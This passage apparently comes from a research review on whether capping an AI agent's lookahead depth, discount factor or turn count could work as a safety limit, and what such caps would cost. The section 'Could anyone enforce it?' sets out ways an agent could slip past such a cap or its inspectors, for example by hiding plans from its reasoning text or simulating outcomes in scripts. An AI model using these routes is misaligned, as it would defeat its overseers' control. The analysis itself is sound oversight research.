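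In one example from Breakout, the ball is falling and the agent needs to move its paddle left. When the value function rates the actions directly, it rates moving left highest. With one step of search, it instead rates the situations that follow each action, and it rates the one after moving left lowest, so the agent moves right. The agent had nearly always moved left in such positions during training, so it had little experience of what follows the other actions and overrated those situations. The one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of situations in Breakout and about 2% in Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions.

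Hallak and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the estimated values of actions that the trained agent wouldn't have chosen. They based the penalty on how much each action's estimated value changed after one step of search, which indicates how unreliable the estimate is. With the penalty, even a one-step search improved on the original agent. Scores kept rising with depth, and a four-step search often more than doubled them. In Beam Rider, it raised the score about fivefold.

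They also trained agents from scratch with the search switched on, so that the value function learned about the situations the search reached. After two days of training on the same hardware, agents with four-step search scored 17,929 in Asteroids and 4,021 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 2,093 and 1,644 for agents with one-step search. These effects are much larger than those Hamrick and colleagues found for depth. Some of the gain probably comes from additional computation, because an exhaustive four-step search examines many more situations than a one-step search. Hamrick and colleagues kept the number of simulations the same when they varied depth.

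A value function can be accurate only in familiar situations, so limiting search depth may hurt an agent's performance much more in unfamiliar situations than on the tasks it trained on.

### Cutting the objective

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and option B, which gives a reward of 10 after 12 steps. With γ = 0.95, B is worth 10 × 0.95¹², or 5.4, so the agent chooses B. With γ = 0.8, B is worth only 0.69, so the agent chooses A. The next table shows how the choice depends on the search and on the discount factor. Each value function is accurate for the discount factor in its column.

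| How the agent looks ahead | No discount (γ = 1) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, then a value function | B | B | A |
| Fifteen steps, then a value function | B | B | A |
| One step, then nothing | A | A | A |

With a value function, search depth makes no difference. At γ = 0.8, the agent turns down the reward of 10 even though the fifteen-step search finds it.

The last row shows how a limit on search can also limit the objective. If the agent stops after one step and treats everything later as worth zero, it optimizes only the immediate reward. Sikchi and colleagues make the same point with their bound. Without a value function, the error ε is as large as the optimal value, so the possible loss can be very large. Anyone citing a result about "planning horizons" therefore needs to check what value, if any, the planner assigns to what follows the last step of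 its plans.

The agent switches from B to A when γ falls below about 0.825, where the effective horizon is just under six steps. So an agent with a six-step effective horizon will still wait 12 steps for a reward ten times as large. If B paid only 2, the agent would switch at a γ of about 0.944, where the effective horizon is about 18 steps. How much a given γ hurts performance depends on how much larger the delayed rewards are than the immediate ones they compete with.

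In the worst case, cutting the goal short loses far more reward than a shallow search does. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) bounds the loss when an agent plans with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its task. If the model is exact and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the difference between the two effective horizons, each equal to 1/(1 − γ). Planning with γ = 0.9 when the task has γ = 0.99 can therefore lose up to 100 − 10 = 90, out of a possible 100.

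A simple example comes close to that limit. One option gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing. The other gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 values the first at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. But the task is scored with γ = 0.99, which makes the options worth 6.8 and 93.2. The agent gives up about 86 points even though its model, search and value estimates are all correct.

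### A low discount factor that doesn't shorten the goal

A planner can use a low discount factor (γ) even when the agent's objective is long-term. In *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) describe a planner that does this by adding part of the long-run value function to the reward at every step. They prove that the agent reaches the best long-run policy if it alternates between planning this way and recalculating the long-run value of the resulting policy.

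Option B shows how this works in a task whose true discount factor is 0.95. Suppose the planner uses 0.8 but receives an extra reward at each step, equal to the long-run value of the situation it has just reached multiplied by the gap between the two discount factors, here 0.15. The payment of 10 contributes only 0.69 to the planner's estimate, and the extra rewards along the way contribute 4.72. The total is 5.4, exactly B's value at γ = 0.95, so the planner chooses B.

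An inspector who saw only the discount factor of 0.8 would conclude that the agent's effective horizon was five steps, when it was actually 20. A cap on the objective has to cover everything that enters the reward, including any forecasts of later success. Developers can also use a low discount factor to make planning easier while keeping the long-run goal. Good performance in that case is weak evidence of how well the agent would do under a real cap.

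### When planning for a shorter horizon does better

Jiang and colleagues show that a lower discount factor can improve an agent's performance, even when performance is measured over the long run, if the agent has estimated its world model from limited data.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner treats chance patterns in its data as real. Suppose an agent has tried a door twice and both times happened to reach a rich room. Its model then predicts that the door always leads there. A planner with a long horizon may build an elaborate plan on this unwarranted prediction, while one with a short horizon relies on it less.

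They fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of rules for how actions change the situation. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, barring ties, which is to take the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and in a problem with ten situations and two actions it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies there are to choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one looks best by luck. Their bound on the total loss therefore has two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as γ approaches its true value. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects data.

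Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Each action could lead to any of five situations, with randomly chosen probabilities, and the true discount factor was always 0.99. An agent saw 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of random behaviour, each ten steps long, and estimated its model from them. It then worked out the optimal policy for that model under discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The researchers scored each policy in the real problem, using the true discount factor.

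The best planning discount factor was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, though it rose as the agents got more. On average it was between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps in a task with an effective horizon of 100. A discount factor of 0.99 did badly with few trajectories, and 0.3 did badly with many.

The same pattern appeared when they limited search depth. In RockSample, a standard test problem for planners, they gave a tree search an accurate simulator but only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, yet an intermediate depth of no more than 20 steps always did best. The best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Even with a perfect simulator, a sparse search predicts the future unreliably, so looking further ahead can add more noise than information.

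These results give some support to the view that capping an agent's objective can have little effect on its performance, but the random problems were unusually favourable to short horizons. Since every action could lead to half of all the situations, the effects of a choice probably faded within a few steps. The problems included nothing like writing a test that catches a bug thirty turns later. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study planning with an accurate model and find that the loss from a shorter horizon depends on the structure of the rewards and of the transitions between situations, so a discount factor that does no harm in one environment can greatly reduce performance in another.

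The benefit also disappears as the model improves. A short objective may not hurt an agent that predicts poorly, because it couldn't have used a longer one, but it makes a more capable agent give up plans that would have worked. If developers measured how much a cap reduces the performance of today's agents, they might well underestimate the reduction for later ones.

### The discount factors behind the game results

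The game-playing agents that did well with little or no search had long objectives. AlphaGo Zero doesn't discount, since it trains its value function on the final result. The only reward in Go comes at the end of the game, and with γ = 0.99 per move, it would keep only 13% of its weight 200 moves before the end. MuZero also had long effective horizons, of 100 and 200 steps.

Setting γ slightly below 1 makes sense in tasks without a fixed end, because without discounting the total reward can be infinite, which makes it impossible to compare policies. Efroni and colleagues also note that problems with a smaller discount factor are generally easier to solve. Both reasons favour some discounting, but neither requires an effective horizon as short as the one a safety cap might impose.

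Even in games, the effect of a lower γ would depend on when the rewards arrive. In Atari, points come throughout the game, so a short objective favours points that can be won soon. In Go, the only reward comes at the end, so discounting mainly favours quicker wins. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. One line of play gives a 90% chance of winning after 100 moves and another gives a 60% chance after 20, with losses taking as long as wins on each line. With γ = 0.99, the safer line is worth more (0.29 against 0.16), but with γ = 0.95 it is worth only 0.005 against 0.07, so the program would choose the riskier line.

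These agents relied on a value function or policy with a long horizon to account for outcomes beyond the search, so the results on search depth don't measure how much a short objective would reduce long-run performance. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same agent with several discount factors, keep its search constant, and score every version on the full long-run result.

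## Does looking further ahead improve a language model's decisions?

Language models make better decisions when they consider what an action will lead to, but in most experiments they have gained little from looking more than a step or two ahead. The main exceptions are systems that predict the consequences of their actions almost perfectly.

The evidence for language models is less direct than that from games. A language model that plans in prose has no setting for how many steps ahead it looks, so researchers have either studied the lookahead in its written reasoning or built a planner around the model to simulate a fixed number of steps.

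### Lookahead in written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and in a game this often includes passages such as "if I play here, they must block there". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, turned these passages into search trees and tested whether the written lookahead affected the models' moves. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board until one has four in a line. Models' training data probably includes much less about this game than about chess or Go, so models are less able to play it from memory.

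Twenty-seven language models played a tournament of 1,404 games, with each pair meeting four times. Thirteen of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provide only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14. GPT-5 converted each of their 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree of the moves considered, the possible replies to each, and so on. A human annotator built trees by hand for 140 of these pieces, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases.

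Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, entered the tournament at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, it searched larger trees and won more. But a larger tree may be deeper or may just include more candidate first moves.

The trees were mostly shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), so a typical model searched no further than the opponent's reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. Earlier research on people playing the same game inferred depths of 4 to 6 plies, with experts searching deepest.

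When Chen and colleagues used both depth and breadth to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) but depth wasn't (p = 0.82). This comparison is weak evidence on its own because it includes only 14 models, the models that searched more deeply also tended to search more broadly, and nobody varied a single model's depth while holding its breadth fixed. The evidence from individual moves is stronger.

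### Do the deeper moves affect the choice?

Suppose a model's reasoning covers two candidate moves, A and B. The position scores 3 right after A and 2 right after B. The model also writes down the opponent's best replies, which would change the scores to −5 for A and 1 for B. A player who uses the replies chooses B, while one who ignores them chooses A.

Chen and colleagues fitted two decision rules to the models' actual moves. The "full-tree" rule works back from the deepest positions in the extracted tree, assuming that each player picks their own best move. The "myopic" rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. Both rules score positions with a formula that counts features such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. The researchers fitted the formula's weights separately for each language model. They left out one of the 14 models because it produced too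 few usable trees.

The myopic rule predicted the moves better for all 13 remaining models. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule mixed the two by giving the deeper positions a weight between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. When the researchers used a more generic scoring formula, the weight was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so a few models may make some use of deeper moves. By contrast, the earlier research on people found that the tree-search rule consistently fit better than the myopic one.

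"Myopic" here refers to search depth. The models still played to win, and the scoring formula works like a simple value function. It treats an opponent's three in a line as bad because of what the opponent could do next. The language models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more often. These models look a lot like a much weaker version of a game program that searches one step ahead and relies on its value function for the rest.

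To test whether the reasoning caused the moves, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three models. They deleted some of the text, presented the rest as the model's finished reasoning, and had the model answer immediately. Deleting only the passage that announced the decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. They then deleted both that passage and a "branch" (all the text about one candidate move and what might follow it), and put parts of the branch back. The table gives the share of moves that changed in each model.

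| Text deleted along with the final decision | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The branch, except paragraphs that discuss only the candidate move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The branch, except those paragraphs and ones that discuss only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

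The models depended on what they had written about the chosen move. With the shallow text restored, they repeated their original move more than 95% of the time, and restoring the text about replies as well made almost no difference.

The experiment has a weakness, though. If the model looked four moves ahead and then wrote "so the centre square looks strong", the researchers' method would treat that sentence as shallow and put it back, because it mentions only the candidate move. The model could then follow the conclusion without the analysis behind it. The comparison of choice rules is less open to this objection, because conclusions that depended on deeper moves should have made the full-tree rule fit better.

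The study also covers only one game, and models with visible reasoning may plan differently from those with hidden reasoning. The comparison with humans is loose because researchers inferred people's search depth from their moves but read the models' depth from their text. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out deep lookahead but not use it. The network may be poor at carrying a value back from the end of a line of play to its first move when the relevant text is spread out. It may rely on rules of thumb about threats. Or it may have learned to give little weight to its predictions of distant positions. That would be sensible if those predictions are often wrong, since Jiang and colleagues found that planners with inaccurate models do better with shorter horizons.

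### Language models trained on board games

Training on a game improves a model's moves, but doesn't necessarily teach it to look ahead. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The models earned reward for choosing the best move, which a program had calculated beforehand by searching every position to the end of the game. After training, they found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models using the same answer format.

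Nagar and Tan then examined how the networks represented the board. In the best-performing model, training made the stage of the game much more prominent, but strategic facts, such as whether the player must block or has a guaranteed win, remained weakly represented throughout. The trained models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board only 57% of the time. A player who worked out the consequences of each move would presumably choose matching moves more often, although ties between equally good moves account for some mismatches.

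These measurements come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they would miss any search in the written reasoning. The study also didn't measure how far ahead the models looked. Still, it illustrates how a model can learn moves that are good for the whole game from an outside program's full-depth search, possibly without searching much itself.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) got large gains from search. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model entirely on text records of board games. Given a chess position, it can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each and write out the resulting position. It learned to make these estimates from Stockfish, a top chess engine. It predicted the next position correctly in practically every chess puzzle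 they tried, and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions unlike anything in normal play.

Without search, the model's estimated chess rating was 2,923. The researchers then added a Monte Carlo tree search in which the language model supplied the legal moves, the resulting positions and the estimates. The rating rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, 3,131 with 500 and 3,209 with 2,000. By the usual Elo formula, the version with 2,000 simulations would score about 84% against the one without search. The improvement is large, though smaller than KataGo's in Go.

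Schultz and colleagues also taught the model to search in its own text. They trained it on written-out trees up to three steps deep, which included carrying values back to the first move, so that it could produce such trees in a single response. In tests with up to four candidate moves and two steps of depth, it played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position its first estimate favoured the wrong move, and it found the only winning move after following its three best candidates one step further. They measured search by the total length of the text, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from depth.

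So language models can benefit from lookahead under the right conditions. This model made nearly perfect predictions, had value estimates from a very strong engine and was explicitly trained to use a search tree, and we can't tell which of these mattered most. Coding agents usually have none of these advantages to the same degree. Schultz and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to design a good value function for general conversational tasks.

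### Simulating websites and software

Some agents for web browsing and office software have an explicit search depth. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a planner built around OpenAI's GPT-4o. At each step, the language model proposes a few actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "disk" into the search box, and describes in a few sentences how each would change the page. To plan further ahead, it proposes another action on the predicted page and describes that result too. It then rates each predicted sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent carries out the first action of the highest-rated sequence and plans again from the real page that results.

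Simulating one step ahead raised the agent's success rate on 100 tasks on real websites to 37%, from 26% without simulation. On two other sets of tasks, the rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6% and from 20.2% to 25.0%. Having GPT-4o rate the proposed actions without simulating their results gave only a small part of the benefit.

Gu and colleagues then tried planning horizons of one, two and three steps on the same 100 tasks. All three beat the agent without simulation, but the gains were smaller at two and three steps. The main reason was that GPT-4o, when continuing from a predicted page, tended to generate whatever action would complete the task, even if that page offered no such option. Every sequence then seemed likely to succeed, so the ratings no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

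A one-step limit would therefore not have hurt this agent's performance. Even at one step, the agent took the future into account, because a rating of "on track" is a rough forecast of whether the whole task will succeed. The rating plays the same role as MuZero's value function.

Trying actions on the actual site avoids invented pages. On resettable copies of websites, a tree search that explored real pages succeeded on 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer's 23.6%. But it took about ten times as long as acting without search, and it wouldn't be safe on a live shop, where an agent can't take back an order.

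In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a screen and an action and asked which of two screens would come next. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then asked the models to plan whole tasks, and another language model checked the plans against tutorials. Between 50% and 65% of the plans matched the correct procedure. Choosing between two screens is much easier than writing a plan from nothing, so the difference between these results doesn't measure how quickly predictions get worse as models look further ahead.

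When the models had a relevant tutorial, 85% to 95% of their plans matched the procedure. They seem to have failed at long plans largely because they didn't know how the particular software worked.

Mei and colleagues built a planner that looks up tutorials before it simulates, and compared it with WebDreamer at horizons of one to four steps. WebDreamer improved up to two steps and then got worse. The planner with tutorials improved up to about three steps before it declined, and did better than WebDreamer at every horizon. Better information about the software thus lengthened the useful horizon, though it was still short.

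Their other results suggest roughly how much an agent would lose without explicit simulation. On a set of desktop tasks, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 59.1% of the time without simulation or tutorials, 60.4% with tutorials alone and 67.8% with both. Adding simulation to tutorials therefore raised the success rate by about seven percentage points. Most of that benefit came from a minority of decisions, since a version that simulated only when the agent had several distinct options ran 84% fewer simulations and still succeeded 66.4% of the time.

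*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026) also found that the benefit of lookahead depends on knowledge. After each attempt at a text-based game, the agent writes down short facts it has learned, such as the location of a hole in a frozen lake, and then uses them in a search that simulates up to about three steps. Lookahead without the facts could make performance worse. With the facts, adding lookahead raised the total reward in three household tasks from 4.7, 15.5 and 10.6 to 21.3, 22.9 and 19.5. In a crafting game it made little difference (149.7 and 150.3). The results varied a lot between runs, and the main comparisons didn't vary the search depth.

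### What if the predictions were exact?

A program can sometimes replace the language model's guesses about what will happen. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the rules of a small simulated world and write code that calculates the result of each action. They accepted the code only if it ran properly and never broke the conditions they had declared for the world. In one world, a software team has to ship features while keeping down bugs and technical debt (shortcuts in the code that cause trouble later). The score after 12 steps is features shipped, minus bugs, minus half the debt.

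| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Looking three steps ahead with the verified code | 7.5 |
| Looking three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
| A simple rule of thumb, with no world model | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

Planning with the code worked as well as planning with the true rules, while planning with the language model did worse than acting at random. But whenever the program couldn't read the language model's reply as a valid next state, it treated the action as having changed nothing. The zero therefore reflects both wrong predictions and badly formatted answers, and Schwoebel and colleagues don't know the proportions. An action that seems to change nothing looks useless to a planner, so formatting errors alone could have steered the planner away from productive actions.

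The comparison has other weaknesses. The code-based planner looked three steps ahead, but the one using the language model looked only two, because even that took 86 seconds per game. The language model was small enough to run on a laptop, and the test used a single simple world. The result is good evidence that inaccurate lookahead can do harm, but we can infer little from it about how well a leading model would predict.

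Schwoebel and colleagues explain the harm with a formula. If each prediction has a probability ε of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that t predictions in a row are all correct is (1 − ε)ᵗ. Their small model got 60% of single steps wrong in this world, while Schultz and colleagues' chess model got 0.4% wrong even in unusual positions. The next table applies the formula to these two error rates and two in between.

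| Error per step | Correct after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

These figures exaggerate the problem, because an agent doesn't need a perfect prediction to make a good choice. They do show that a fairly modest improvement in accuracy can make it useful to look more steps ahead. A ten-step plan is nearly always based on at least one mistake when the error rate is 20%, but more often than not it is free of mistakes when the rate is 5%.

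Code won't provide accurate predictions in every setting. When the researchers asked a language model with 7 billion parameters to write code for worlds with more interacting rules, the share of correct predictions fell from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Larger models could presumably handle more rules. A coding agent also has an unusual advantage because it can often copy the software and run it. If the agent repairing the online shop can do this, it can test whether a change to the tax function breaks the invoice page instead of guessing.

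### What would a cap on lookahead cost?

Limiting agents that predict consequences in prose to one or two simulated steps would probably reduce their performance only slightly at present. WebDreamer did best with one step, and the four-in-a-row players made little use of anything beyond their own next move. Banning simulation altogether would reduce performance more, by around 5 to 11 percentage points in the experiments with web and desktop agents. Those figures come from models released between 2024 and 2025, and no one seems to have measured this effect for a newer agent on long software tasks.

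A shallow search was also mostly enough for training MuZero, but a good value function may have made up for the missing depth. WebDreamer had only a rough three-level rating instead, and deeper search stopped helping because its predictions became inaccurate, much as in the simulated control tasks.

The difference matters because, as with Jiang and colleagues' planners, a cap on the horizon that does little harm only because predictions are poor does more harm as predictions improve. Mei and colleagues' tutorials raised the best horizon from about two steps to three, and the chess model with near-perfect predictions kept improving up to 2,000 simulations. Both results suggest that inaccurate prediction is a large part of why language-model agents stop benefiting from looking further ahead, though neither experiment varied prediction accuracy alone.

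### Could anyone enforce it?

In a planner like WebDreamer, the depth is a number in the software that a developer can set to one and an inspector can check. But this setting limits only the planner, and the language model inside it can still reason about later steps when it proposes an action or rates a page.

If an agent plans in prose, an inspector would have to work out its planning depth from the text. Chen and colleagues' method did this accurately in four-in-a-row, where every move has coordinates and the players alternate. Software work has no natural unit for counting steps, so "Fix the tax function, then update the invoices" could count as two steps or as sixty turns. Outside inspectors would also need the full reasoning, which was unavailable for 13 of the 27 models in the tournament.

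Another approach is to train the model to plan in a fixed format. Schultz and colleagues' model could follow an instruction about the depth and breadth of its written search, and it produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of nearly 6,000 positions. But that model writes only game notation, while a general-purpose agent could plan elsewhere in its text. A model that writes a tree of the requested shape might also look ahead inside its network, as researchers have found evidence that the chess program Leela does.

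A model's text can also mislead an inspector by including plans that the model barely uses. The four-in-a-row players wrote out deep lines of play that had little effect on their moves, so a rule against writing deep plans might remove them from the text without changing any decisions. If developers penalized such plans during training, models might also learn to plan without writing it down. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that oversight based only on reasoning text may miss whatever drives a model's behaviour.

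Developers could cap the length of the reasoning, which is easy to measure. But a length cap restricts breadth as well as depth, and breadth was what predicted wins in four-in-a-row. The cap could easily hurt performance more than a limit on depth alone, and a model could still fit a long, narrow plan into a few sentences.

A coding agent can also look ahead by running a simulation instead of reasoning through each step in text. It could write a script that simulates ten thousand orders under each version of the tax function, run it with one command and read a one-line result. Schwoebel and colleagues' code simulated about 15,000 steps per second, while the language model took three seconds per step. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict which programs the agent may write and run, but running programs is most of what makes a coding agent useful. A limit on turns is much easier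 to enforce because the software that runs the agent can count them without interpreting what the agent writes.

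## What does a language-model agent lose when it may take fewer steps?

Game experiments on search depth are little help in estimating how much a turn limit hurts an agent's performance. A chess program that looks two moves ahead still plays until the game is over, whereas an agent that has to stop at turn 20 may leave the work undone. The chess equivalent would be a program that must stop playing after its twentieth move and gets credit only if it has already won. None of the experiments on MuZero, Go or Hex tested such a limit. A good value function can't make up for the missing turns. If the coding agent correctly judges that the repair is nearly finished but has no turns left, the shop's customers still pay tax twice.

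A turn limit can lower an agent's success rate in two ways. It makes some tasks impossible, because even a perfect agent would need more turns. It can also make the agent do worse on tasks that can be finished within the limit, because it has fewer chances to gather information and correct mistakes. Better training can reduce only the second kind of loss.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

As with chains of predictions, if each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

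n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is, because a gain of less than one percentage point per step can make the tasks an agent can manage ten times as long.

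The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a turn limit lowers an agent's chance of success. If a task needs 40 steps and each step takes one turn, an agent limited to 20 turns cannot finish it, so it loses whatever chance it had without the limit. The last two columns of the table show that chance.

| Success per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 40 steps | Chance of completing 200 steps |
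| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | about 7 steps | 1.5% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 96% | 82% |

The limit costs an agent with 90% success per step almost no successes, because it would nearly always have failed anyway, but an agent with 99.9% success per step loses many. Tests on weak agents can therefore make a turn limit seem almost harmless, much as poor predictions made limiting lookahead seem almost harmless.

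METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a real-world counterpart of this length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the time horizon of leading models on software tasks was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, each doubling means the error rate per step has roughly halved. A fixed turn limit would then rule out a growing share of the tasks that agents could otherwise do, unless agents also got more done in each turn. METR's measure doesn't show whether they do, because it is based on human working time rather than the agent's turns.

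### Errors that spread and errors that agents can fix

Real agents' errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave seven language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not reach that point until turn 69.

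Part of the explanation is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. The researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This also happened in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But when the researchers let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong.

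Reasoning also lets a model do a lot of work in one turn. Given many words at once, GPT-5 could correctly add up 2,176 of them at least 80% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A turn limit restricts how often the agent can get new information from its environment, but it doesn't restrict this kind of work, because the model already has everything it needs.

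The assumption that one mistake ruins the whole task is often false too. In Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues' *LUMINA* (2026), agents play small games in which a program can work out the best action at every step. In one game, the agent deletes items from a list until the list matches a target, and it cannot restore an item. In another, it searches a tree for a particular node by opening branches, and a wrong branch only wastes a turn. The paper reports low success rates over long games even where a high share of the individual actions were optimal, as the formula predicts. But it notes that some environments allow retries, so an agent can succeed despite several poor steps.

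A few spare turns can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a task when mistakes only waste turns. Suppose a task needs 20 successful steps, each attempt at a step works 90% of the time, and a failed attempt uses up one turn. With a limit of 20 turns, the agent has to get every step right on the first try, which happens 12% of the time. With 22 turns it finishes 62% of the time, and with 25 turns 97%, so further turns can add at most 3 percentage points. We should therefore expect success to rise steeply once the limit exceeds the length of the task and then level off.

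### What happens when a trained agent has fewer turns?

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how success changes with the turn limit, before and after reinforcement learning. The experiments used small Qwen3 models and four kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid with holes in the ice. In the programming tasks, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises the program. The other two kinds involve calling software tools and querying a database. The prompt always stated how many turns the agent had left, and a task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

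The table shows the percentage of tasks a 4-billion-parameter model solved after training that rewarded only the final result. The figures in parentheses compare these results with those of the same model before training.

| Task | Quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 28.7 (−1.6) | 55.1 (+6.0) | 68.1 (+9.4) | 72.4 (+10.8) |
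| Programming (10 turns) | 29.2 (−4.8) | 48.0 (+4.5) | 56.0 (+8.7) | 59.0 (+10.7) |
| Tool use (24 turns) | 2.5 (−0.5) | 17.6 (+2.0) | 27.0 (+5.8) | 30.2 (+3.8) |
| Database queries (10 turns) | 23.1 (0.0) | 32.2 (+3.4) | 37.4 (+5.6) | 46.0 (+12.5) |

Halving the number of turns lowered the trained model's success rate by 11 to 17 percentage points, and allowing only a quarter of the turns lowered it by 23 to 44 points. At a quarter of the turns, the benefit of training disappeared or reversed. The reversal was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters, which solved 42.8% of the programming tasks before training and 31.5% after. But in FrozenLake, the 4-billion-parameter model kept a lead of about eight points at a quarter of the turns when trained with either of two other methods, which give more detailed feedback on individual steps.

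Impossible tasks don't explain all of the loss. To identify them, Zhu and colleagues calculated the shortest route across each FrozenLake map and, for tool use, counted the calls in a reference solution. The tightest limits did put some of these tasks out of reach, but both models solved far fewer than remained possible. In the programming and database tasks, every turn is a complete attempt, so a perfect agent could solve any task in one turn. The fall from 59% to 29% in programming therefore came entirely from tasks that were still possible, because the agent had fewer chances to see test results and try again.

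### Why did training help less under tight limits?

Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions. They took situations from the middle of runs, half from the trained model and half from the untrained model, and had each model propose 16 next actions in every situation. In FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of an action, assuming perfect play for the remaining turns. In programming, they scored each proposed program by the share of tests it passed. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones.

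After a mistake, the result was the opposite. In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In programming, they had a smaller model damage the code so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. When both models continued from the same mistakes to the end, the trained model succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake cases and the other model in 38.6%. In programming, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the other in 22.9%. The trained model's advantage also appeared mainly in the later part of a run.

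The programming comparison would give a low score to a program that fails most of its tests but reveals where the bug is, even if submitting it were a sensible step. The exact values in FrozenLake avoid this problem, and the trained model did even worse there. The researchers acknowledge that the planted mistakes only approximate the ones agents make themselves. We also don't know whether much larger models would behave the same way.

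If language-model agents lose much when they may take fewer steps, they differ from MuZero, which in most tasks could stop searching after training and lose little. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on whole tasks mostly improved the agent's ability to recover from mistakes, and recovering requires extra turns. A limit on turns therefore removes much of the benefit of that training.

### Can an agent learn to manage with fewer turns?

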